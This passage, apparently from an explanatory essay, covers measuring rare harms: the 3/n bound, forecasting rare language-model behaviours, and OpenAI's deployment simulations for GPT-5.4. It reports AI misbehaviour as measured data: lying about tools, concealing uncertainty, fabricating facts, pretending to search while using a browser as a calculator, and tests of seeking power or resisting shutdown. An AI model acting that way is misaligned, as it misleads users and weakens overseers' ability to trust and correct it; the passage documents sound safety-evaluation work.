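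Without further assumptions, the original records show only that the reoffending rate for all 1,000 defendants is between 6%, if none of those detained would have reoffended, and 46%, if all would have. Many methods narrow this range by assuming that judges' decisions depended only on what is in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a way to evaluate models when that assumption fails.

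The problem can get worse once a model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can leave a model arbitrarily far from the one it should converge to. In one of its examples, the model accepts a single type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. The data then contain nothing that could correct the model's estimates for the applicants it rejects.

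Random assignment can recover some of the missing outcomes, as it did for schools and hospitals. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, a lenient judge's releases show what happens to some of the defendants a stricter judge would have detained. But this can't recover outcomes for defendants no judge would release. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

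### What a clean record proves

With rare harms, testers may see every outcome and still have no harmful ones to count. A clean record does put a limit on the risk, and the limit is easy to derive. If each of n independent cases has a probability p of harm, the chance of no harm in any of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or 2.996, so

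p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that harm occurs less than once in a million cases, a tester therefore needs about three million cases without harm. The 400 plants in the earlier example ran for ten years without a catastrophic failure, which supports a limit of only about 1 in 1,300 per year, compared with the engineer's figure of 1 in 10,000.

If one harm occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million cases. A system with a true rate of one in four million is much safer than its developer claims, but it still has a 53% chance of failing by causing at least one harm in three million cases.

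The rule gives an upper limit only for the average risk across cases like those tested, and a small group may face a much higher risk. The cases also have to be independent, so a million slight variations on one prompt provide far less evidence than a million unrelated conversations.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

AI developers rarely test a model on millions of prompts before release, though it may later answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to close this gap with work done largely at Anthropic. Ordinary tests record whether each prompt produced a harmful answer, but a prompt that the model refuses a thousand times in a row may still have a small chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues therefore measure that chance, which they can often calculate from the model's output probabilities.

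They then look at how this probability grows among the most dangerous prompts. Suppose the top 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have about a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about a 1 in 10 chance.

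In general, the method gives a prompt with probability p the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls in a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This needs far fewer prompts than the 3/n rule, but it relies on an assumption about prompts that nobody has tried.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests per substance for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability of a specified harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. The forecasts were too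 low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller experiment used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment varied Claude's instructions for different jobs and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. The method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

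In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger batch of prompts from the same source. They therefore test whether the method can extrapolate to up to 1,000 times as many prompts, but not whether it can handle different kinds of prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

### Misbehaviour rates before and after release

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had the new model write one instead. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were real, the new model had few clues that it was being tested.

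The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They revised the forecasts in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. The table compares some of the revised forecasts with rates from about 700,000 real conversations. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
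|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Its forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. But the total forecast rate across all 20 categories was only 15% below the observed total, partly because some of the errors cancel out.

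Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test compares the simulation with the assumption that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful when behaviour changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

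Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations to find the source of the errors. The simulation didn't reproduce the observed rates, as a perfect one would have, mostly because its technical set-up differed from the live system's. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without that problem, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

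Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. But only OpenAI can see how often its models misbehave in private conversations, so outsiders depend on the company to learn whether a forecast was right.

Pre-release tests still can't reliably detect the rarest harms. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For its WildChat test of about 100,000 conversations, OpenAI calculates that a behaviour must occur about three times in 100,000 responses for the test to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This follows the 3/n rule, where n is the sample size.

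These comparisons check rates rather than single conversations. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about one of every 310 responses. Even with a perfect forecast of that rate, a user could not tell whether a particular answer was one of them. Jones and colleagues estimate a probability for each prompt they test, and they can check it by running the prompt many times. But for larger deployments, they forecast how dangerous the worst prompt is likely to be without identifying it.
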